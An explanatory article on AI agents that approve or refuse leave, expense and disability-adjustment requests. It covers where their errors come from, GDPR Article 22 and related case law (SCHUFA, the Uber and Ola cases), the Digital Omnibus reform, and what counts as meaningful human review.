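# Contestability and human review when AI agents make routine employment decisions

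## What do AI agents decide about workers, and what does contesting a decision involve?

Routine employment decisions are the frequent decisions an employer makes about the working conditions of existing staff, such as who may take Friday off, who may swap a shift, whether a taxi fare counts as a business expense, and whether someone with an illness may start later. They do not include hiring and dismissal. Managers and human resources (HR) clerks used to make nearly all of these decisions, but software companies now sell AI agents to make them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that reads a request, looks up records and rules, and takes the next step itself, such as refusing leave in the HR system. These agents are one part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers.

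An agent, like a manager, can wrongly refuse a request. Contestability is a worker's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. In *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, Konjen (2025) argued that better software is not enough without "institutional mechanisms for contestability", through which employees can challenge the data about them and put it in context. The paper is conceptual, with no experiment or survey, and discusses performance scores. Its argument also applies to leave requests, because the worker often knows a relevant fact that is missing from the record.

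### One leave request, step by step

Suppose a call-centre worker types into the company's chat window, "Can I take Thursday and Friday of next week off? My sister is moving house." The AI model receives the message with the employer's instructions and a list of tools, which are small programs it can call to look up information or change a record. It turns the message into the fields the HR system needs: annual leave, two full days, a start date and an end date. If a field is missing, the agent asks for it. Microsoft's *Using AI Agents to review leave requests*, a demonstration scenario for companies that build agents with its tools, begins the same way.

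Next the agent retrieves the rules, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits the staff handbook into passages, picks those closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the model's input. A tool call then fetches the worker's record. Oracle's *Enhanced Time-off Assistant*, a 2026 agent for Oracle's HR system, checks a request at this stage for non-working days, minimum and maximum duration, overlapping absences and an insufficient leave balance. It then submits the request. Oracle does not describe the agent as approving anything.

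An agent with wider powers also checks staffing. Suppose the policy requires at least eight of a team's eleven people to work each weekday. The calendar shows three colleagues away on both requested days, so granting the request would leave seven at work. The model compares that number with the rule and may then approve the request, refuse it or pass it to a person. The employer's settings determine which of these actions it may take alone. MangoApps, a maker of workplace software, offers three settings for its leave agent: suggestions only, a proposal that the manager confirms with one tap, and an automatic mode in which the agent "acts when confident" and returns only critical or high-impact decisions to the manager.

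In this case the agent refuses. It sets the request to "declined" in the HR system, adds an entry to the log and sends the worker a message. The whole process may take a few seconds.

Older software can also refuse leave, but it uses a fixed rule engine, in which somebody has set every condition in advance. NICE's *Approval Rules*, a help page for call-centre scheduling software, describes how an administrator drags sliders on a staffing chart to set the levels at which the system will approve a request, send it to a manager or decline it. The worker picks dates from a form, so there is no sentence to misread, and the same inputs always give the same result. However, the sliders can't account for the sister's house move. An agent can consider a reason like that, or an exception written into the policy in ordinary prose, but it has to interpret both the request and the policy and can get either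 one wrong.

Other software only makes recommendations. Paychex (2026), an American payroll company, announced a time-off agent that gives a reviewer a recommendation and the reasons for it, based on holidays, staffing thresholds and scheduling conflicts. The manager is still supposed to make the decision.

### Where the errors come in

The agent may misread the request. Workday's *Workforce & Frontline Management Skills*, a guide for administrators of another large HR system, warns that the software can misinterpret questions, for example by treating Tuesday as Monday. That error would turn a request for "Thursday and Friday of next week" into one for Friday and Saturday. Some requests never reach a decision. SAP's *Applying for Half-Day Leave in Joule* concerns workers who asked SAP's assistant for half a day off. The assistant repeatedly asked whether they wanted the morning or the afternoon,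 because it did not support half-day leave.

The policy may be out of date, or the agent's copy may differ from the worker's. The American company Ramp sells an agent that checks expense claims. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the agent uses its own structured version of the employer's policy, while employees see a separate document. Changing one does not change the other, and employees get no notice when the agent's version changes. The agent also cannot interpret images or hyperlinks, so if the policy only links to the hotel limits for each city, the agent assesses claims without them.

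In *Absence AI Agent says the request was submitted successfully*, a post on Oracle's forum, a user testing the company's absence agent reported that the agent confirmed a leave request but no absence record appeared in the system. One forum post is thin evidence about how often this happens, but it shows that the message to the worker and the entry in the HR system are separate outputs that may not match.

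The call-centre worker's leave request was also refused because of a bad record. One of the three colleagues had cancelled her leave by telling the team leader, but nobody updated the calendar. Nine people would actually be at work, or eight if the request were granted, and eight is enough. This is a wrong refusal, meaning one where the rules, applied correctly to the true facts, required granting the request. The agent's arithmetic was correct, so checking its reasoning would not reveal the error.

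### Two more requests, and what each rests on

A payroll clerk with rheumatoid arthritis asks to start at ten instead of eight because her joints are stiffest in the early morning. Company rules require a medical report. The agent finds none in her file and refuses her request because the report is missing. She gave the report to the occupational health service months ago, but it is stored in a system that the agent can't access, for good reasons of medical privacy.

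A sales engineer claims €190 for a night in a hotel, and the AI agent refuses the claim because the travel policy sets a limit of €150. The same policy lets a line manager agree to a higher rate in advance when a trade fair fills the city. The engineer's manager had done so in a chat message, but the engineer did not attach the message to his claim.

Each of the three workers has a good case on the facts, but their legal claims differ in strength. The clerk's is the strongest, because the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all require employers to make reasonable changes for a disabled worker unless the burden or hardship would be excessive. Her employer therefore cannot treat the request as a favour. The right to paid annual leave varies by place: EU law guarantees at least four weeks and British law 5.6 weeks, but American federal law guarantees private-sector workers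 none. Even where the entitlement is strong, the employer usually has a large say over which days are taken, and the call-centre worker's dispute is about two particular days. The expense claim rests mainly on the contract and the employer's own policy, although a few places, including California, require employers by statute to reimburse necessary work expenses.

The clerk can argue that the rule about documents is itself unlawful if the employer applies it too rigidly, while the sales engineer will mostly have to argue that the company misapplied its own policy.

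### What the software decides without a person

The makers' documents are most specific about expense claims. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* describes three outputs: approval recommended, review required and rejection recommended. The employer can let the agent approve claims on its own, for instance below $1,000 or for particular departments, and this is on by default for some new customers. Ramp describes no automatic rejection, but it lists human review of every recommended rejection among the "common configurations", so the employer chooses whether to require that review. Reviewers can always overrule the agent.

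Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* reports that more than 1,000 finance teams were using its expense-review agent less than six months after launch, leaving reviewers with the 10–15% of transactions that need judgement. Ramp also says early customers kept accuracy above 99%, but it does not explain what counts as accurate, and a single figure for all claims can hide a high error rate among rejections. If the agent assesses 1,000 claims at 99% accuracy and marks 50 for rejection, ten assessments are wrong. If all ten are rejections, one rejection in five is a mistake.

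The largest public deployment on record is in the United Arab Emirates. *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (2025), from the federal government's HR authority (FAHR), announced an agent for more than 50,000 employees that offered 108 services and automated 80% of their self-service HR transactions. By April 2026 it offered more than 136 services, and FAHR's *HR AI Agent* (2026) put its response time at seven seconds or less, "without direct human engagement". Neither announcement mentions refusals or what an employee can do about one. Other large employers are developing agents too. In August 2025, iTnews' *Coles Group to test agentic AI on staff leave booking* reported that the Australian retailer was working on an agent to book leave for its 120,000 staff.

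The makers of these agents are more careful with disability requests. Workday's *Meet HR Service Agent* (2026) shows a worker with an injured foot who asks to work from home for six weeks. The agent lists the medical report and occupational health consultation she will need and drafts the request, and a named HR specialist gives final approval. But a worker who gives up after reading the list of documents never receives a refusal, so she has nothing to contest.

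Automatic refusals of leave are already common, and they come from rule engines. In *7 Benefits of Automating Time-Off Requests*, the American payroll company Paycom advertises "removing the manager from the process" and an immediate approval or denial under the employer's settings. Pacific University's *New Paycom Update* tells hourly employees that the system will now deny any request that exceeds the hours they will have accrued by the date of the leave. The makers of AI agents mostly advertise automatic approval, while simpler software issues many of the refusals. That division may not last, because an agent that can record an approval in an HR system can record a refusal without new technology, and the employer controls the setting.

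### The parts of a challenge

To contest a refusal, a worker first has to know that software made it. If the call-centre worker believes her team leader turned her down, she may tactfully let the matter drop, and she has no reason to suspect that the calendar was out of date. In Ramp's product, employees cannot see the agent's assessments.

She also needs specific reasons. If she were told "eight people required, three already on leave", she could reply that one of the three is coming in, but "staffing levels" gives her nothing to check. Ramp's agent records its rationale, the policy text it relied on and the version of the policy, but in a log for reviewers. Employers can also give the agent private notes that employees don't see. In Ramp's example, an upgrade rule carries the private note "VP level and above", which the sales engineer could not contest because he would not know about it.

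Workers can do little with the reasons for a decision unless they can also add facts. The sales engineer needs somewhere to attach his manager's message, and the clerk needs a way to show that her report exists, preferably without entering her medical history in the chat window.

The next step is human review, in which a person with the information, time and authority to change the decision examines it. A helpdesk employee who can only read the refusal back to the worker does not qualify. Paycom lets managers override an automated decision if they give a reason, so they have the authority, but whether they have the time and information depends on the employer. Pacific University's notice names a person to contact with questions but doesn't mention an appeal.

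A deadline matters more for some requests than for others. The call-centre worker wants days off next week, so an answer in three weeks would be no use to her. The clerk is in pain for every week of delay. The sales engineer can wait, unless he needs the €190 soon.

If the reviewer agrees with the worker, the employer has to provide a remedy, and reversing the entry in the system may not be enough. Once the leave dates have passed, the employer can only offer other days or some compensation. If the clerk came in late while she waited, someone should also take the late marks off her record.

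The last part of the procedure is protection from retaliation. The person who hears the challenge often also assigns next month's shifts, and a worker may reasonably decide that disputing one hotel bill is not worth the bad feeling. Even if every other part is in place, workers will not use the procedure if they expect to suffer for it.

### Review before the decision or after it

Employers can have a person review a decision before it takes effect (prior review) or only after the worker objects (review on request). Ramp's option of sending every recommended rejection to a human reviewer is prior review. A manager who overrides a Paycom denial because the employee complained is doing review on request.

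Prior review has the obvious advantage of not depending on anyone complaining. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent produces 100 wrong refusals and a reviewer who looks at one spots the error 60% of the time. Prior review then corrects 60. If only one worker in five objects, review on request by the same reviewer corrects 12. Whatever the figures, the share of errors corrected on request can never exceed the share of wrongly refused workers who object.

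However, a prior reviewer usually sees the same file that the agent saw. All three refusals here happened because that file lacked a fact: the colleague's cancelled leave, the report at occupational health, or the manager's chat message. A reviewer who checked each refusal against the records would probably have confirmed it. Prior review is good at catching a misread date or a misapplied rule, but a missing fact tends to emerge only when somebody asks the worker. An employer could ask before refusing anything, by sending the worker the intended refusal with its reasons and allowing a day or two to reply.

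Prior review also takes time, and a request can fail just because it waits too long. ServiceNow's *Track and manage team schedule* describes scheduling software in which a manager must approve time off at least two days before it starts. After that, the system rejects the request automatically, even though nobody has decided to refuse it.

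## When does the GDPR's rule on automated decisions apply to a refused request?

The main European rule on decisions made by software is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its first paragraph gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The rule applies whether or not the software uses AI, so it covers call-centre scheduling software with sliders as well as an agent that reads chat messages. It binds the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. For these requests, the controller is usually the employer.

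If a refusal falls under Article 22, the employer can leave it to software alone only if one of three exceptions applies. The employer must also give the worker extra information about how the decision is made, and she can ask for a person to step in. If Article 22 doesn't apply, she still has the general data protection rights, such as getting a copy of her data and having mistakes in it corrected, but the GDPR gives her no right to have a person look at the decision. The right of correction is little help to the call-centre worker, because the wrong entry concerned her colleague's cancelled leave and people can only demand correction of data about themselves.

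### What the Court of Justice decided about credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. Noguera (2024), in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, reprints the judgment with a commentary. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court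 of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that the rule applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word widely. It relied partly on recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles and help judges interpret them. Under that recital, a decision "may include a measure", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court therefore counted a calculated probability as a decision. On the second condition, everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates a person. On the third, the Court accepted the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

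A score is itself an automated decision when somebody else "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then have got the logic of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision, or from the bank, because the bank generally would not know the logic.

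The Court also called Article 22(1) "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not the person invokes it. Before using an agent, an employer therefore has to work out whether its refusals will be lawful.

After SCHUFA, the first condition will rarely be an obstacle for a worker. An entry marked "declined" is a decision. The automatic rejection of a leave request that a manager left unanswered for too long is very probably one too. The rule is harder to apply to a worker who gives up after reading the agent's list of required documents, because SCHUFA concerned a definite output that somebody else used.

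The rule doesn't seem to require that a decision evaluate anyone personally, so it can cover an agent that only compares seven people at work with a minimum of eight. Employers could argue otherwise from Recital 71, which refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, such as performance, health or reliability. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, not narrow it, and the article itself has no such limit. It covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that other processing counts too. The EU's data protection authorities took that view in joint guidelines first adopted in 2017. Their example was a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, which is an automated decision even if nobody has profiled the driver.

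### When the agent recommends and a manager confirms

Many of these products only recommend a decision, and a manager clicks to make it final. An employer might assume that this click takes the decision outside Article 22, and many companies assumed something similar before 2023. Noguera points out that a bank employee also made the final decision on the loan in OQ's case. He expects the ruling to affect other sectors that rely heavily on automated outputs, including employment.

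Ramp's expense agent can mark a claim "rejection recommended", which is similar to giving it a low credit score. If managers refuse nearly every claim with that mark, the sales engineer can argue that the recommendation was the decision and that the manager's click was a formality.

The Court's reasoning may not extend to a single employer, though. The Court was concerned about a gap that arose because one company held the formula and another made the final decision. An employer that runs the agent and also employs the manager can't use that division to justify withholding information from the worker. A court could ask directly whether the manager had a meaningful part in the outcome, rather than focus on the recommendation, and that question concerns the quality of human review.

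A high rate of agreement also may not show whether a manager reviewed the claims. Suppose all 100 of the claims recommended for rejection in a month really broke the policy. A careful manager would confirm every rejection, and so would one who clicked "confirm" without reading. To tell the two apart, a judge would need to know how the manager handled doubtful claims, for instance whether anyone asked the sales engineer if he had permission for the higher rate.

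### The threshold of significance

Most arguments about routine employment decisions will be about the last condition, that the effect is serious. SCHUFA is little help here because it concerned a refused loan, which is the GDPR's own example of a serious effect.

The authorities' guidelines treat an effect as legal if it affects someone's legal rights or status, including rights under a contract. Examples include cancelling a contract and denying a benefit that a statute grants. A similarly significant effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one. The relevant factors are whether the decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person. The guidelines give examples about credit, health care, jobs and education, but none about a day off or a hotel bill. The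 guidelines do not bind the courts.

The closest case law comes from Amsterdam. The ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola ran their European data processing through Dutch companies, so drivers, mostly from the United Kingdom, sued them there for access to their data. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions covered by Article 22. The judges therefore had to decide which of the firms' small, repeated decisions were significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

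In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court applied the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to only one type of decision. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid, with no human involvement, and the court held that this affected the drivers' rights under their contract. The court did not apply the rule to the allocation of rides. Uber's matching system, which pairs batches of nearby drivers and passengers, had some influence on the drivers' work, but the court found no legal or similarly significant effect.

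The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a broader view on 4 April 2023. It agreed about the deductions, and it also found the threshold met for the automated allocation of rides and the setting of fares, because those decisions bear on what a driver can earn. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles in both. Ola had to give information about its "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles, which played a part in who got work. The drivers were also entitled to see the internal profiles and performance tags that the companies kept on them. (A separate judgment of the same day, on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, turned on human involvement.)

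The appeal court's result is easier to explain by the combined effect of all the allocations on a driver's income than by the effect of any single one, because one ride may be worth only a few euros.

It is unclear how much this helps an ordinary employee. Two courts in the same city disagreed about the same matching system, and a Dutch appeal judgment does not bind judges in other countries. The drivers were also unusual because software determined nearly all their earnings. A salaried call-centre worker receives the same pay whether or not she gets Thursday off. The reasoning applies best to software that assigns shifts to hourly workers, who earn less when they get fewer shifts.

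### The three refusals under the test

Assume that the agent refused all three requests on its own, so that only the effect is in dispute.

The sales engineer's claim resembles the Ola deductions. Ola kept money that a driver had earned, and the engineer's employer is not repaying money he spent on its business. If the travel policy forms part of his contract and promises the higher rate once a manager has agreed, the refusal affects a contractual right, and Article 22 sets no minimum sum for legal effects. The employer will reply that the software's refusal doesn't remove a contractual right, and that he can attach the manager's message and resubmit the claim tomorrow. That reply is good only if the agent assesses the second claim afresh instead of rejecting it as a duplicate. The engineer has a respectable argument, but a court could well decide that the effect of a €190 refusal is trivial.

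The call-centre worker is in a weaker position. She can argue that the refusal has a legal effect, because without approval she would breach her contract by staying away. Her employer can answer that she already had to work on those days, so the refusal changed nothing. That answer is not conclusive, because a refused loan also leaves the applicant where she was, yet recital 71 lists it as an example. Still, missing a sister's house move seems less serious than being unable to borrow. The result might be different if she had asked for the two days to attend her father's funeral, or if earlier refusals had kept her from taking the leave the law guarantees her.

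The payroll clerk has by far the strongest case. The refusal affects her health and perhaps her ability to stay in the job, and it denies her an adjustment that the employer has a statutory duty to make. The system recorded a refusal, and she has to keep starting at eight until somebody reverses it, even if the employer says that the agent merely asked for a medical report.

An employer can't easily sort requests like these in advance. The same agent handles requests for leave for a house move or a funeral, and it can't tell them apart if the worker enters only the dates. The prohibition applies even if no one complains, so an employer that lets the agent refuse any leave request on its own risks refusing some unlawfully. It could reduce the risk by having the agent ask for the reason, or by sending all refusals to a person.

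### Whether minor refusals add up

A worker might argue that refusals add up over a year, even if each one is minor. If the agent wrongly refuses to reimburse the sales engineer for a €190 hotel bill every month, he loses €2,280 in a year. If it rejects nine out of ten of the call-centre worker's leave requests because the records always show her team as short-staffed, she has in effect lost control over when she takes leave.

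The wording of Article 22 counts against this argument because it refers to "a decision", in the singular, and to the effects of that decision. The refusals may also have separate causes, such as a missing receipt in March and a misread date in June. It would be odd for the ninth refusal to become unlawful because of eight others that were lawful when the agent made them.

The Amsterdam appeal judgments support the argument, since no single ride allocation would pass the test. The guidelines' reference to prolonged impact also supports it. SCHUFA supports it indirectly, because the Court rejected a narrow reading that would have let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting a process into parts and calling the important part mere preparation.

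The argument is strongest where one rule or one faulty record causes all the refusals, such as a staffing threshold or an out-of-date calendar that the agent applies to the worker every week. She can then ask the court to judge the effect of that single measure. Ride allocation also involved a single measure applied repeatedly. Unrelated mistakes are much harder to present as one decision, even if they leave the worker equally badly off.

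### The exceptions, and why consent is a weak one

A significant refusal by software alone is still lawful if it fits one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

An employer will usually look first at the exception for decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Answering leave requests and paying expenses are part of performing an employment contract, but automating those decisions may not be necessary. The authorities interpret "necessary" strictly in their guidelines, so an automated decision doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method would work, and managers have long answered leave requests without software. The authorities do accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for a post may need software to sift them. A retailer with 120,000 staff could try the same argument about leave, but a firm with 80 employees would struggle to make it.

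The exception for decisions authorised by EU or national law requires the law itself to contain suitable safeguards. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that these include measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data, and the person's right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. The German court seriously doubted that the country's provision on credit scoring was adequate. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court, but warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if it had no valid legal basis. A general right for managers to run their business is unlikely to meet these requirements.

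The remaining exception is explicit consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers this unlikely for most data processing at work. A worker who fears that refusing will annoy the employer isn't choosing freely. A consent clause in the employment contract is especially weak, because the worker can't strike it out and keep the job. Workers can also withdraw consent at any time, so the employer would need people to handle the requests of everyone who refused or withdrew it.

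Consent might be valid if workers had a real option to have a person decide instead. For example, an employer could let them choose between an immediate answer from the agent and an answer from the team leader within two days, with no disadvantage for those who wait. Few workers would have reason to feel pressured by that offer, especially if the team leader didn't seem annoyed when they chose to wait.

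### Health data and the clerk's request

Article 22(4) further restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, even where an exception applies. The employer may use such data only if the person has given explicit consent or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest under a suitable law. The employer must also protect the person's rights and interests.

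Article 9(2)(b) of the GDPR lets employers handle health data where employment law requires it, and a personnel department would ordinarily rely on this ground when it reads a medical report. Article 22(4) leaves that ground off its list. So an HR specialist may read the clerk's report and decide on her start time, but an agent may not make the same decision alone on the same ground. In practice, the employer has to rely on explicit consent, despite its weaknesses.

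The employer would have a weak case for saying that the agent never used health data, even though the agent refused the request because a document was missing. The clerk had to describe her arthritis and stiff joints to explain what she wanted, and the agent processed that description to work out which rule applied. The Court of Justice also held in 2022 that the sensitive categories include information from which sensitive facts can be inferred. A judge could still distinguish between reading about an illness and basing a refusal on it.

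The same problem can arise with ordinary leave, because a chat window encourages workers to give reasons, and some will type "I have chemotherapy on Thursday". The agent that decides routine leave then holds health data, and Article 22(4) applies if the agent weighs that reason in a decision with serious effects. Employers could have the agent pass such messages to a person straight away.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

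In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The article would allow automated decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

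The first change is minor, since "only where" still forbids automated decisions in all other cases. The second would matter a great deal to employers, because their claim that automation is necessary could no longer fail simply because a manager is able to answer leave requests. The decision would still have to be "necessary", but it is not obvious what that would then require. According to the accompanying recital, a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. An employer could use this to compare two agents, but not to work out when a manager should decide instead.

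The Commission's reason was legal certainty, which has some merit. A person could make almost any decision if the employer hired enough people, so on the strictest reading the contract exception would hardly ever apply. The proposal also kept the paragraphs on human intervention and health data, so the sales engineer could still demand that a person look at his claim, and the clerk's medical information would keep its special protection.

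Critics think the change does more than clarify the rule. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. In *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for such decisions to be allowed only when necessary. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the package as a whole weakens employees' data protection rights.

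The critics' concern about necessity is well founded for routine decisions. The change would make more refusals by software lawful, so more workers would have to ask for a person after the decision instead of being protected before it. Workers who never object would lose the most. The United Kingdom has already loosened its own version of the rule.

The first draft from the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, appeared in February 2026 to drop the changes to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A milder amendment followed in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to the second draft, describes a text that leaves the prohibition, the right and the three exceptions unchanged. The clarification about contracts moved to recital 38, under which a decision should be able to count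 as necessary even if a person could also make it. A May draft from the Council again opens the article with the person's right "not to be subject to" an automated decision.

Moving a sentence from an article to a recital weakens it but still leaves it some legal value. An employer could cite recital 38 in court, but a judge would have more freedom to set it aside. Supporters of the reform dislike this method in general. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the Council was cutting text from the statute, adding to the recitals, and giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The spring drafts' changes to Article 22 fit that description.

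The package would also excuse some controllers from telling people how their data is used, if those people can be expected to know already. In the May draft, the recital on this exemption rules out the field of employment, so employers could not use the exemption to avoid telling workers about an agent.

EU governments took longer than planned to settle their negotiating position. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech industry association AAVIT, reported that the Council took the item off its agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

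The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from the civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft. But the political camps were still far apart in early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission can't start until it does. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that every line can still change until they agree. As of December 2026, an employer that sets up an agent must therefore satisfy the existing Article 22, including its stricter test of when a decision is necessary for a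 contract.

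## What counts as human review under the GDPR?

The legal result depends on whether a person enters the process before or after a refusal takes effect. If a manager takes a meaningful part beforehand, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 22(3) applies if the agent decides alone, the refusal has serious effects, and the employer relies on the contract or on consent. It gives the worker the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, express her point of view and contest the decision.

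An employer whose managers properly review refusals beforehand therefore owes workers no human intervention afterwards. Suppose an HR officer had studied the payroll clerk's request for a later start and wrongly confirmed the refusal. The clerk could still sue under disability law, but the GDPR would not entitle her to a second review. If the agent had refused the request alone, either the decision would have been unlawful or she could have demanded that a person examine it. Employers thus have a reason to involve a person in every refusal, and the cheapest way to do so is to have someone who only clicks "confirm". The European authorities try to prevent this in their guidelines on automated decisions, where they warn that a controller can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

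Offering human review after a decision does not remove the need for an exception either. In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter about software that selects tax returns for checking, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) told the country's tax administration that it could not justify automated profiling simply by offering human intervention after the decision. By the same logic, an employer that has no valid ground for letting an agent refuse disability requests can't fix that by letting employees appeal.

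Article 22(3) sets no deadline for human review. Under the GDPR's general rule, the controller has a month to respond to a request, plus two more if it is complicated. The call-centre worker's sister would have moved house long before then. Requesting review also doesn't suspend the refusal. Under the guidelines, however, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the worker adds. The sales engineer could therefore submit his manager's chat message, which the agent never saw.

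### The tests for a meaningful part

The word "meaningful" comes from the guidelines, not from Article 22's description of a solely automated decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A person who weighs a software recommendation together with other factors meets this standard, but someone who routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result does not. The employer should also record who takes part in the decision, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

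The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a much more detailed consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and the final version that July. The guidance is not legally binding, and a court could disagree with it. It is useful because it considers how reviewers work day to day as well as their job descriptions.

Reviewers can have the authority to correct a system and still not use it. The draft describes a manager who receives an automatic email about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person. The manager may have every right to correct it, but nobody has explained how. Staff at Polish employment offices could correct the software that profiled jobseekers, but they rarely did. The software recorded every correction, and a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check and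 that they would have to explain themselves. Payroll software that makes managers type a reason before overriding a refusal could discourage them in the same way, although a written reason also helps anyone who later checks the decision.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to know how to make the decision themselves and to understand roughly how the software reaches its results, though they needn't be programmers. A team leader who confirms leave refusals, for example, should know that the agent takes staffing numbers from the calendar and that the calendar is sometimes wrong. The authority's draft cites an Austrian ruling that a controller must train and instruct reviewers so that they don't accept the software's results uncritically.

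The requirement to consider all relevant data matters most for the three refused requests, because the agent's file was missing a fact each time. The draft gives a similar example. Software flags a warehouse employee for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer needs access to such information and sometimes has to contact the worker. If the process doesn't allow this, the decision may still count as solely automated.

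In the clerk's case, an HR officer who can't see the occupational health records is missing the same information as the agent, but giving the officer those records would expose more medical information than the decision needs. The officer could instead ask occupational health to confirm that a report exists and that it supports a ten o'clock start, so nobody outside the medical service would have to read the diagnosis.

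The reviewer must also actually consider the case, which depends a good deal on workload. Under the draft, review is less meaningful when the reviewer has less time, but no fixed number of minutes suits every decision, and decisions with smaller consequences may need less time. Daily quotas are a bad sign, as is work so routine that the reviewer no longer influences outcomes. In the 2025 letter, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens added that time pressure or a confusing system can make a decision "solely automated" even when a person is involved. The tax administration had told the regulator that people were involved in more than three-quarters of its 100 or so selection tools. The regulator replied that the administration still had to find out whether that involvement was meaningful.

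Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The draft suggests having them decide some cases before they see the software's answer, and planting errors to see whether they notice. A manager who confirms a leave refusal for an employee who never asked for leave clearly isn't reading the cases, which a high approval rate alone can't show. The draft treats the share of outcomes that reviewers overturn only as a starting point for further investigation.

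Reviewers who are monitored may stop questioning the software if they suspect that someone is counting their mistakes, as in the Polish offices. The draft therefore recommends that organisations check the quality of reviews without punishing people for honest errors.

### Why Uber's reviewers did not persuade the court

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a review process of this kind in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Deactivation means suspending or closing a platform worker's account, which stops the worker from earning through it. The case concerned four drivers, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Uber had told them they had broken its terms by committing fraud.

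Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software flagged possible fraud, but members of a specialist risk team then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. On paper, this procedure is stricter than the one most employers would use for a leave request. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted Uber's argument in 2021.

The appeal court concluded that the Uber employees' part in the decisions was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees had, and had not given the drivers a chance to be heard. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, also notes the lack of personal contact. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" argument.

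The drivers were suing for information about how Uber had reached its decisions. Their right to learn the logic depended on whether those decisions were automated in the sense of Article 22, so the court had to decide only that, not whether Uber must restore their accounts. The drivers' union ADCU reported that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the order to disclose the information.

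The Uber ruling may be a better guide to what an employer has to prove than to what genuine human involvement should include. The law firm BDK Advokati, in *Uber judgment*, considers it a source of specifics on human involvement, but the court did not hold that two reviewers are too few or that a team in another country can't review a driver's account. Another company could perhaps win with the same procedure if it kept proper records and could show that its reviewers were trained and listened to the drivers.

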